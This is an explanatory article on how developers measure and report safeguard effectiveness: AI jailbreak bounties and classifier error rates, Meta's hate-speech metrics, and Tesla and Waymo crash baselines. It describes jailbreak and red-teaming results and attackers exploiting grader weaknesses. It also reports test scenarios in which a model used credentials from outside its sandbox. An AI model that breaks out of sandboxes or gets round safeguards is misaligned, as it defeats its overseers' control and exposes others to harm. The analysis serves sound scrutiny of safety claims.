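# Self-reported effectiveness figures for safety safeguards: methods, disclosure and conflicts of interest

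## What a safeguard effectiveness figure is and who publishes one

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or limit harm from a system, such as automatic emergency braking in a car or a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to culture a dangerous virus. A safeguard effectiveness figure is a published number for how well a safeguard works, for example the share of attacks it blocks or the number of crashes it prevents. The figure is self-reported when the organisation that built or sells the safeguard also measures its effectiveness and publishes the result. Carmakers, social networks, antivirus vendors and drug companies all publish such figures. AI developers started more recently, and much of the testing behind their figures still happens inside the companies, as the Indian newspaper Business Standard reported in November 2026.

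That same month, Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5.2 model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests in early testing than with the previous version and described the safeguards as equally robust. Readers can't tell from the 55% figure alone whether the drop is an improvement, because that depends on which requests the safeguards stopped blocking.

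### The common safeguards in AI products

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines safeguards as technical measures that developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Four kinds appear in most large AI products.

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer shows the model many sample requests with good answers, including some where the good answer is to decline, and adjusts it until it declines similar requests without being told to. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, acknowledges that a model that refuses a blunt request may comply once someone rephrases it, splits it into steps or sets it in a different context. A prompt that gets around a model's safeguards in this way is called a jailbreak.

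A classifier is a model that labels a request or an answer as allowed or not allowed, and it usually runs alongside the main model. Developers place classifiers on the input, the output, or both. An output classifier can cut off an answer while the main model is still generating it. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older Claude model answers instead.

Account monitoring covers a longer period of use, with the developer keeping logs and looking for patterns that no single request would reveal. The developer can then end sessions or refer cases to a human reviewer. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* describes a company report that came out of this work. The report covers misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 by spyware vendors, state-sponsored propaganda groups and others. In one case, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application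 for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible.

Finally, access limits determine who can use which products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations must apply through a verification programme to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those areas.

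Developers stack these measures so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this approach defence in depth. Stacking makes an effectiveness figure harder to interpret, because the figure may describe one layer or the whole stack. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the company adds standing safety instructions before every conversation, than through the programming interface without those instructions. A customer who builds on the interface without them should therefore look at the weaker result.

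### Two kinds of error

A safeguard that sorts requests can miss a harmful one or block a harmless one. The table shows both errors for an invented test in which a filter receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 90 (correct) | 10 (miss) | 100 |
| Harmless request | 18 (false positive) | 882 (correct) | 900 |
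| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Three standard figures come out of these cells:

- The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get past the safeguard. If every harmful request here counts as one attempt, it is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Publishers often turn it round and advertise a block rate of 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard wrongly blocks: 18 out of 900, or 2%. AI developers also call this over-refusal.
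- The refusal rate is the share of all requests that the safeguard turns away, rightly or wrongly: 108 out of 1,000, or 10.8%.

The refusal rate is the weakest of the three as evidence of safety. A filter that blocked 108 requests at random would have the same refusal rate of 10.8%, but on average it would stop only about 11 of the 100 harmful requests. A filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but makes the product useless, so an attack success rate means little without a false-positive rate. Even a refusal that looks correct can be the wrong response. In a paper that Business Standard summarised, Anthropic's researchers gave the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It scores well on a refusal test but fails a person in distress, who may need a sympathetic answer and directions to human help.

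Some developers do publish both error rates. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.1, the document that reports tests of a model at release, Anthropic stated that the model gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's rules, up from 97.27% for its predecessor. It wrongly refused 0.08% of harmless requests, against 0.05% before, a difference well inside the margin of error. Together, the results suggest a real gain in safety with little or no increase in wrongful refusals. The trade-off is often worse. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused harmless ones more often.

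Figures from live use tend not to separate the two errors. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June 2026, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers the whole "filter blocks" column, including both correct and mistaken blocks. Some blocks were mistaken. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a case in which the question "What is protein?" was redirected to a weaker model.

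The 55% drop in blocks for Fable 5.2 belongs in the same category. If the traffic and the rules stayed the same, and the new version still catches every harmful request the old one caught, then every block that disappeared was a false positive, and at least 55% of what the old version blocked was harmless. This is quite plausible, since Anthropic had said in June that it tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests. But a laxer filter could produce the same drop. Only a figure for missed harmful requests would separate the two explanations, and the assurance that the safeguards are "as robust as before" doesn't include one.

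Testers can run a fixed list of harmful requests or use red-teaming, in which people or other AI models deliberately try to make the safeguard fail through role-play, misleading instructions or repeated questioning. Results depend heavily on how long the testers may keep trying. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), drawing on the International AI Safety Report, puts the success rate of one family of attacks at about 50% when the attacker gets ten attempts.

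### Where the figures appear and who relies on them

AI developers publish their figures in several kinds of document. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes a system card with each model release and, every three to six months, a risk report that gives its overall view of the dangers. Launch announcements include a few selected figures for a wider audience. Social networks publish transparency reports with counts of the posts and accounts they removed, and vendors of security products put detection rates in their marketing.

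Readers of these documents care about different errors. Users and business customers run into false positives every day and hardly ever see a miss. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that customers gave feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Regulators and the general public have more reason to worry about misses, because most victims of an attack are not the developer's customers. Governments also want figures they can act on. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse, which is a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough.

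Investors are the newest audience for statements about safeguards. Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* counted nearly a third of its 335 pages as risk disclosure. In the prospectus, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports, the company told investors that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate and that people may circumvent its classifiers and monitoring. Its launch page for Fable 5 in June had introduced the model as one it had "made safe for general use". The two statements are compatible, but the launch page alone would leave a reader more confident than the prospectus would.

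### Capability figures and safeguard figures

Published reports mix safeguard figures with figures for what a model can do, and the two are easy to confuse. The announcement that included the 55% drop in blocks also included a capability figure for Mythos 5.2, which rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities. A higher figure means the model is more useful to defenders and more dangerous in the hands of attackers, but it doesn't measure whether a filter would stop those attackers.

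Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are an unusually clear example of the difference between a model's capability and what users can get from it with safeguards on. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed the cyber capability of the two together, because they are the same underlying model, and judged it the strongest of any model it had released. Only a test with the safeguards switched on can measure what an ordinary user can extract from each. The Frontier Model Forum says its members also assess capability and safeguards separately. Developers first assess whether a model could enable severe harm, and if it could, they add safeguards and assess those.

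The summary of a system card can give capability results and safeguard results a few lines apart. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judges the model capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. It also judges the model's cyber safeguards to be about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. A third finding is harder to classify. As an agent carrying out tasks on a computer, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Anthropic ran that test without the extra safeguards it applies in the live product, so the result describes refusal training alone. The low rate is worrying for that layer, but it doesn't measure the protection customers have.

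A sandbox is a sealed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. The figures therefore measure the model's inclination to break out, not how well a properly built sandbox would contain it.

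### Why the developer measures first

Developers have good reasons to test their own safeguards. They have the model months before anyone else, and a weakness is easier to fix during training than after release. They can switch off individual layers to see what each contributes. They know how they trained the model and where the filters are likely to be weak. They also have the traffic data, so only Anthropic could have counted blocks across its website, its coding tool and its other products, as it did for Fable 5.2.

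Outsiders can do part of this work, but mostly with access that the developer grants. Some details are also commercially sensitive or would help an attacker. It therefore makes sense for developers to keep measuring, and the AI Security Institute asks that third parties either gather some of the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, acknowledges that internal teams bring institutional knowledge but may have blind spots from organisational bias.

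The difficulty is that the developer fills every role. It chooses the test, including how many attempts an attacker gets, then runs it and decides which layers are on. It grades the answers, increasingly with the help of other AI models. Business Standard reports Anthropic's own caution that such a model may rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if it also contains harmful information. The developer also decides what result would count as failure. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi says Anthropic gets most of these decisions right but complains that it gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, without making clear what higher number would have triggered it. At OpenAI, the company's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review such decisions.

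The developer then gains from a good result. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, two weeks after filing its prospectus and ten days before its stock-market debut. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), which covered the debut, noted that the launch figures for speed and price came from the company's own tests and commercial terms. The 55% figure is also the company's own. This does not make it wrong, but in medicine, company-funded trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do.

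For now, readers have few independent results to compare with developers' numbers. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI, said there was "remarkably little independent, systematic evidence" on safeguards in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), though he was launching his own ranking. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that at the end of November Amodei called for a law under which government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models and regulators could block a release.

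## What gets counted: units, denominators and thresholds for failure

To produce a headline number, a developer chooses a harm to test for, collects test cases, decides what counts as a failure, grades the model's outputs against that rule and divides the number of failures by a total. Each step requires judgement, so two careful developers could publish very different numbers for the same safeguard.

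The hypothetical filter from the previous section let through 10 of 100 harmful requests, a failure rate of 10% per request. Suppose 20 people sent five of those requests each, and 10 of them got one through. The failure rate per person is then 50%. If all ten answers were too vague to be useful, a developer that counts only detailed answers as failures could also correctly report 0%.

Anthropic's classifier research from January 2025 is a good example because the researchers explained their counting rules in far more detail than would fit in a launch announcement. The systems it covers are now old, and Anthropic had described a successor by January 2026.

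### Choosing the harm and the test cases

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that check both what a user types and what the model answers. They trained the classifiers on example requests and answers that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

The team wanted to stop people without scientific training from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person can't check whether an answer is right and needs precise instructions for most steps of a long process, so one leaked answer is of limited use to them. The team tested for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as prompting approaches that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draw out highly detailed harmful information. This is a reasonable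 test for misuse by novices, but an expert who lacks one detail would need only a much narrower jailbreak, which the headline result doesn't cover.

The researchers wrote ten queries as test cases and ran a bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the ten queries it answered, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total.

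The paper's title mentions "thousands of hours" of red-teaming. The researchers' best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and the abstract's "over 3,000" reflects the low end of that range. They based the estimate on usage logs and corrected it using participants' self-reported hours, which they acknowledge may have inflated it. Hours measure effort but can't serve as the denominator of an attack success rate, because a person can make one attempt in an hour or fifty.

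The choice of queries mattered a lot. Only four reports contained a substantive answer to the hardest of the ten queries, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. If all ten had been as hard as the hardest, the same classifiers would have looked much stronger. The researchers recommend choosing queries that a real attacker would need answered, which is sensible, but whoever runs the test still makes the choice.

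### Deciding what counts as a failure

To grade the participants' answers, the team first put the ten queries to an unrestricted model, which Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and used its answers to build a marking scheme for each query. A language model then marked the participants' answers against the scheme. An answer counted as a success for the attacker, and earned money, if it scored at least half the unrestricted model's average score. The team also applied a stricter threshold that required answers to match the unrestricted model's level of detail.

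Participants submitted 113 reports. The best results depend on the threshold and on whether the unit is a report or a person:

| Detail required | Unit | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Half the unrestricted model's | One report | Nine reports answered more than six of the ten queries, none answered all ten |
| Similar to the unrestricted model's | One report | Five of ten |
| Similar to the unrestricted model's | All of one person's reports combined | Six of ten |

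The researchers concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that works on "the vast majority" of queries. However, nine reports answered seven, eight or nine of the ten queries at half detail, so a threshold of seven queries at half detail would have meant nine universal jailbreaks. The abstract's claim that no jailbreak gave similar detail to an unguarded model on "most" target queries uses a stricter threshold. The best report did this for exactly half of the queries, so one more would have made the claim false.

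Sharma and colleagues have an argument for preferring the stricter threshold. In the highest-scoring reports, they found that participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading. The grader had trouble telling general knowledge from instructions someone could act on, and many answers that scored well were much less useful than the unrestricted model's. So the half-detail count probably overstates what attackers got. But the researchers also admit that the grader may have missed some harmful answers, and the stricter threshold doesn't correct for that.

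A footnote describes another counting decision, about a report that at first appeared to be a universal jailbreak. The team traced it to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, very roughly 100 words, after the output classifier had flagged an answer. It treated this as a fault in the deployment, not in the classifiers. That is fair for measuring how well the classifiers recognise harmful text, but an attacker benefits whichever component fails. A count for the whole system might have been one universal jailbreak instead of none. The researchers deserve credit for disclosing the error, and they rightly conclude that the surrounding software should be tested along with the classifier.

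### Two systems in one abstract

The prototype that withstood the bounty refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The researchers had chosen to put robustness first. They later built a more practical system with a longer list of harmless topics, recalibrated thresholds and a smaller, cheaper model as the classifier, and tested it automatically.

| | Prototype | Later system |
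|---|---|---|
| Harm | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attacks | About 183 active participants | 5,681 automated attempts |
| What counted as a failure | An answer with at least half the unrestricted model's score | An answer covering at least a quarter of the unrestricted model's topics, with at least two harmful ones |
| Result | No report answered all ten queries | Over 95% of attempts refused, against 14% without classifiers |
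| Refusals on Claude.ai | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

The 5,681 attempts were "held out", meaning they used methods the researchers had kept out of the classifiers' augmented training data. The 95% is therefore more informative than a score on familiar attacks, but it is still a result against a fixed list of attacks.

The abstract gives the 3,000 hours and the 0.38% within three sentences of each other, but they describe different systems. People spent the 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, which the abstract calls an "early" system, while the 0.38% is for "enhanced" classifiers that the bounty participants never attacked. A hurried reader could easily miss the distinction and conclude that people spent 3,000 hours attacking a filter that rarely inconveniences users. The team also built a version of the enhanced classifiers to cover the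 prototype's wider range of weapons, with a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on live traffic. It did better than the prototype on recorded prompts from the bounty, but the researchers warn that this result may not be representative, since nobody had designed those prompts to beat it.

The 0.38-point increase in refusals is averaged over all Claude.ai traffic, though most users never ask about chemistry. The researchers sampled 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to 19 extra refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the conversations were about chemistry and that all 19 extra refusals fell on those 50. The filter would then refuse an additional 38% of chemistry conversations. The real effect is probably much smaller, but the paper reports that the increase is more noticeable on chemistry-related queries. For a chemistry teacher, the refusal rate on those queries is more relevant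 than the average.

Refusal figures from different products are also hard to compare because they use different units. The 2025 paper counts conversations. For the first Fable model, Anthropic counted sessions, and for Fable 5.2 it reported the change in blocked requests. A coding session can easily include 100 requests. If a classifier blocks one of them, it has interfered with only 1% of the requests, but the whole session counts as affected.

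The automated test behind the 95% figure graded complete answers. In live use, the output classifier cuts an answer off partway, and the user may already have seen something harmful by then. The researchers checked this on 10,000 answers to attack prompts. The system blocked 96.70% of them and let 330 through, but 117 of the blocked answers had revealed harmful information before the cut-off. Counting those as failures too raises the failure rate from 3.30% to as much as 4.47%. The change is modest, but it means about a third more failures with the same filter.

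### Why attack success was 14% in one test and 86% in another

The paper reports two very different results for models with ordinary safety training and no classifiers. On a random 10% sample of the prompts from the bounty, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time. On the automated test, the model blocked only 14% of attempts, so attacks succeeded 86% of the time. (The two tests used different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap.)

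Most of the difference probably comes from the test cases. For the automated test, the researchers discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful response from an unrestricted model with no safety training, so every attempt in the final set could work. In the bounty sample, even the unrestricted model gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of the prompts. The researchers think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so the answers no longer contained what the marking scheme required. The threshold for a successful attack was also lower in the automated test.

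The two tests agree fairly well once we exclude the duds. In the bounty sample, safety training cut attack success from 16% to 14%, so it stopped about one in eight of the attacks that could work. In the automated test it stopped about one in seven. With input and output classifiers switched on, attack success fell to 0.5% in the bounty sample, or about 3% of the attacks that could work, and to under 5% in the automated test. These comparisons are rough because the percentages are rounded and the systems and thresholds differ.

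So a developer could truthfully advertise an attack success rate of 0.5% or one of just under 5%, and most of that tenfold gap would come from prompts that fail even on an unprotected model. Anthropic led with the higher figure. A very low attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same attacks succeed against a model with no safeguards. If that baseline is 16%, most of the attacks would have failed without a filter.

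The researchers also measured success over a larger unit, a whole weapons project. They assumed that each step of the project succeeds 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Their best participant had got detailed answers to six queries out of ten, so they assumed an attacker had a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a half-detailed one. The attacker's chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, compared with 0.95 for someone using the unrestricted model.

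This is a modest reduction per step. Over five steps, the attacker with the guarded model is about three times less likely to finish, and over 50 steps about 36,000 times less likely. (The paper's simulation gives a median of 100,000 for 50 steps.) The classifiers are the same in each case, so the large number comes almost entirely from the assumed length of the project. It also depends on the steps being independent. Sharma and colleagues point out that in practice people can ask follow-up questions and recover from a mistake, and they present the calculation only as an illustration.

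### What makes a jailbreak universal

The 2025 bounty attached numbers to the word "universal", but the word had no numbers attached when it was at the centre of a public dispute in June 2026.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it claimed that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing", as quoted by the trade publication ITPro. Outside red-teaming organisations had not found one either. Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had got round the model's restrictions. Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that a true jailbreak has to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said that some of the published outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the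 rest contained only general information from public sources. The security expert Bruce Schneier, however, wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks had lasted only days.

On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company said the government's letter gave no specifics, but that the concern appeared to be a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the finding as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and repeated that no tester had found a universal one. It defined a universal jailbreak as a method that can "very broadly" bypass the safeguards and unblock a wide range of cyber capabilities.

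More details came out when the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company now placed all jailbreaks reported so far in a "minor" category, below narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones.

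Two weeks earlier, while both models were offline, Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who runs Luta Security, had said that no jailbreak occurred because the model had simply done standard defensive work. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reports her view and says she was the only outside expert to have read the underlying report. Anthropic had given her the report, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (article excerpted in Willison, 2026, *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*). So the same event counts as no jailbreak by Moussouris's standard and as a minor one by Anthropic's. The government evidently saw enough of a problem to take the model away from foreign users.

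On the published evidence, I think Anthropic was right that this was not a universal jailbreak. The technique finds a few bugs that weaker models can also find, which is far from unlocking a wide range of attacks. But Anthropic's definition would be hard to apply to a closer case, because neither "very broadly" nor "a wide range" has a number attached. Someone who unlocked three kinds of cyberattack out of ten couldn't tell from the statement whether they had found the first universal jailbreak or another narrow one, so in practice the company would decide.

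A claim of "no universal jailbreaks" also allows for any number of narrow ones. Anthropic's June statement says that every safeguard used in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak can still do serious damage if the one thing it unlocks is important enough.

Anthropic accepts that point in its own draft severity scale. After restoring access to Fable 5, it proposed grading cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4 using four scores: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many distinct tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. Breadth is only one of the four. Reviewers can also raise the final grade for a narrow technique if, for example, it turns up a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, but they can't lower it below the calculated grade.

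This is a clear improvement on a yes-or-no count, but it also has a cut-off. If a jailbreak takes the attacker no further than existing tools, the scoring stops and the grade is 0. The Amazon finding would presumably get a 0, given what Anthropic says about weaker models. Whether that grade is right depends on which tools the reviewer thinks an attacker already has, and those tools change from month to month.

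The same document shows that false positives need a definition too. It sorts cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk, low-risk and benign. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk groups. They also block a large fraction of the low-risk requests as a "safety margin", to reduce the chance that something dangerous gets through. A blocked low-risk request raises the false-positive rate if the developer classes it as harmless, but is a correct block if the developer classes it as harmful. The developer could also leave such requests out of both error rates. Readers need to know which method the developer used before they compare filters.

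Anthropic trained a new classifier in response to the Amazon report and said that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The denominator is attempts to use one known technique, so the figure isn't a block rate for jailbreaks in general. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't quantify the increase.

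### Meta's proactive rate

Social networks faced the denominator problem years before AI developers did. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publishes a "proactive rate" for each type of forbidden content, which is the share of the posts it acted against that it found before a user reported them. For hate speech on Facebook in the last quarter of 2020, the rate was about 97%.

Facebook's 97% proactive rate is the share of removed hate speech that the company found without a user report, not the share of all hate speech that it catches. If users publish 1,000 hateful posts and the company removes 50, 48 of which it found without a report, the proactive rate is 96%, even though 950 hateful posts are still online. If users stopped reporting posts, the rate would rise to 100%, although the company would be removing fewer posts.

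In an internal document from March 2021, Facebook employees estimated the figure that most readers probably have in mind. They put the posts that automated systems removed at only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech on the platform. The Wall Street Journal reported the estimate that October, using documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had leaked. The estimate doesn't contradict the 97%, because the two figures have different denominators. Facebook replied that the estimate left out other methods, such as showing suspect posts to fewer people, and that prevalence was the better measure.

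Prevalence is the share of all content views that land on forbidden material. Meta estimates it by having reviewers check a sample of views. For hate speech in late 2020, it was 0.07% to 0.08%. The measure is useful because it includes posts that the company missed and gives more weight to a post that a million people saw than to one that nobody did. But the denominator is all content views on Facebook, so the number will be tiny for almost any harm and can fall simply because people view more harmless content. It also averages over all users, while hate speech tends to be concentrated on particular groups.

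In 2019, a group of academics recruited by Facebook and coordinated from Yale Law School judged these metrics reasonable and recommended that the company publish more data alongside them. In 2022, the accounting firm EY, which Meta had hired, assessed the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that the company had stated them fairly. EY's work is useful evidence that Meta calculated the figures correctly under its own definitions. The proactive rate still doesn't measure how much hate speech Meta catches, so an auditor could approve both the 97% and the 3% to 5%.

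In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop scanning automatically for less serious violations and would generally wait for users to report them. This policy can be expected to lower the proactive rate for those types of content, even if Meta handles every report perfectly.

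## What the figure is compared with, and how failures come to be noticed

Meta's proactive rate goes up when users stop reporting posts, even if the filter stays the same. Any figure that relies on someone noticing failures has this weakness. Most figures also need a baseline, and choosing a favorable one can improve the reported result more than a better safeguard would. Car crash figures are useful for studying both problems because Tesla and Waymo publish theirs in enough detail for outsiders to rework them.

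### Two headline figures

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page gives one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives the counts behind the first figure, 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles. At face value, cars using FSD have major collisions about one-eighth as often as the average US driver.

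Waymo reports on its safety data page that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel through June 2026. It says they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death.

Readers can't use these figures to tell which system is safer. Tesla's figure covers a system supervised by a human driver, while Waymo's taxis drive themselves, with remote staff who can supply information in unusual situations. Tesla counts a collision as "major" if it sets off an airbag or a similar single-use restraint. Waymo's injury figure covers any crash involving its taxis in which someone reports an injury, including pedestrians and people in other cars. FSD drives 63% of its miles on freeways, and Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison. The two companies also compare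 their systems with different groups of human drivers.

### Correcting for safer roads

Cars crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets. Suppose people use a driver-assistance system mostly on freeways, with these invented results:

| | Freeway miles | Freeway crashes | City miles | City crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90 million | 99 | 10 million | 44 | 1.43 |
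| System off | 30 million | 30 | 70 million | 280 | 3.10 |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise 54% fewer crashes per mile than manual driving, even though the system has a slightly higher crash rate on both kinds of road: 1.1 crashes per million miles against 1.0 on freeways, and 4.4 against 4.0 in the city. Its overall rate is lower only because 90% of its miles are on freeways, where crashes are rarer, compared with 30% of manual miles.

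Applying the manual crash rates to the system's own mix of roads corrects the comparison. Over 90 million freeway miles and 10 million city miles, manual drivers would have had 90 × 1.0 + 10 × 4.0 = 130 crashes. The system had 143, or 10% more.

The same effect produced much of the advantage Tesla reported for Autopilot, its earlier driver-assistance system. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), the traffic researcher Noah Goodall studied the company's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021. Based on these reports, Teslas on Autopilot had a 43% lower crash rate than Teslas using only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

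Tesla hadn't published a breakdown by road type, so Goodall took one from a study of 28 instrumented cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph accounted for 93% of the Autopilot miles but only 30% of the manual miles. A separate study of 3,500 drivers indicated that cars crash about twice as often per mile off freeways as on them. The difference in roads alone would therefore make Autopilot's crash rate about 37% lower, even if the system had no effect on safety. When Goodall corrected for road type, the 43% advantage shrank to 10%.

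The 10% is a rough estimate, since it is based on a handful of cars and on the assumption that Teslas follow the same freeway pattern as other vehicles. The large drop is easier to believe, because studies of similar systems in other makes also found that people use them mainly on freeways.

Goodall also used a survey of Tesla owners to estimate that adjusting for driver age would raise the reported crash rates by 11%. He couldn't complete the comparison with the general public because Tesla didn't make clear in its reports how severe a crash had to be before the company counted it.

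The baseline can also change over time. Until early 2021, Tesla separated manual driving with active safety features from manual driving without them. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022 and used only two categories, with and without Autopilot. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the gap in crash rates comes from Autopilot and how much from features such as emergency braking.

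### Four baselines for one system

Tesla now publishes the breakdown that Goodall lacked. Its *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its application for European approval, lists North American collisions and miles by road type for January to October 2025. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reported the release in early September, about a month before a European committee was due to vote on the application.

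In those ten months, cars using FSD had 382 major collisions over 1.91 billion miles, or one per 5.0 million miles. The table compares that rate with four baselines. The first is Tesla's published US average, and the other three are calculated from the dashboard's counts.

| Baseline | Miles per major collision | FSD's collision rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|
| Average US vehicle | 0.66 million | 87% |
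| Tesla driven manually, without active safety features | 0.85 million | 83% |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 1.97 million | 61% |
| The same, weighted to FSD's mix of roads | 2.54 million | 49% |

Tesla explains that it calculated the US average from federal estimates of the vehicles involved in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and from the miles driven by all vehicles. A car can need towing even if no airbag went off, so the national count includes milder crashes than Tesla's own count does. In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published in June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained about this mismatch and said that Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag crashes.

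Some of Tesla's choices make the comparison less flattering to Tesla. The US mileage includes lorries, but the crash count leaves out crashes that involved only lorries and crashes that nobody reported to the police. Both omissions make the average US driver look safer.

Vehicle age accounts for much of the gap between the second and third rows. Teslas without active safety features are mostly early models, and Tesla argues that they best represent the average vehicle on the road, which in North America is 12.6 years old. That is a reasonable baseline for someone replacing an old car with a new Tesla, but the last row is more relevant to someone who already owns a new Tesla and is deciding whether to switch on FSD. Weighting the other way, by applying FSD's collision rates to the roads where people drive manually, gives almost the same result, 48%.

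Even the 49% figure doesn't show that FSD prevents half of all major collisions. Tesla acknowledges that it can't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the complexity of the driving situation. If drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain or at awkward junctions, some of the hardest miles are counted in the manual baseline. The dashboard describes its results as observational associations, not causal estimates, a far more cautious claim than "eight times".

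The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, called the November 2025 version of Tesla's report "marketing puffery". That seems fair for the headline comparison with the average US driver, but too harsh for the dashboard, which gives readers the numbers they need to correct for road type.

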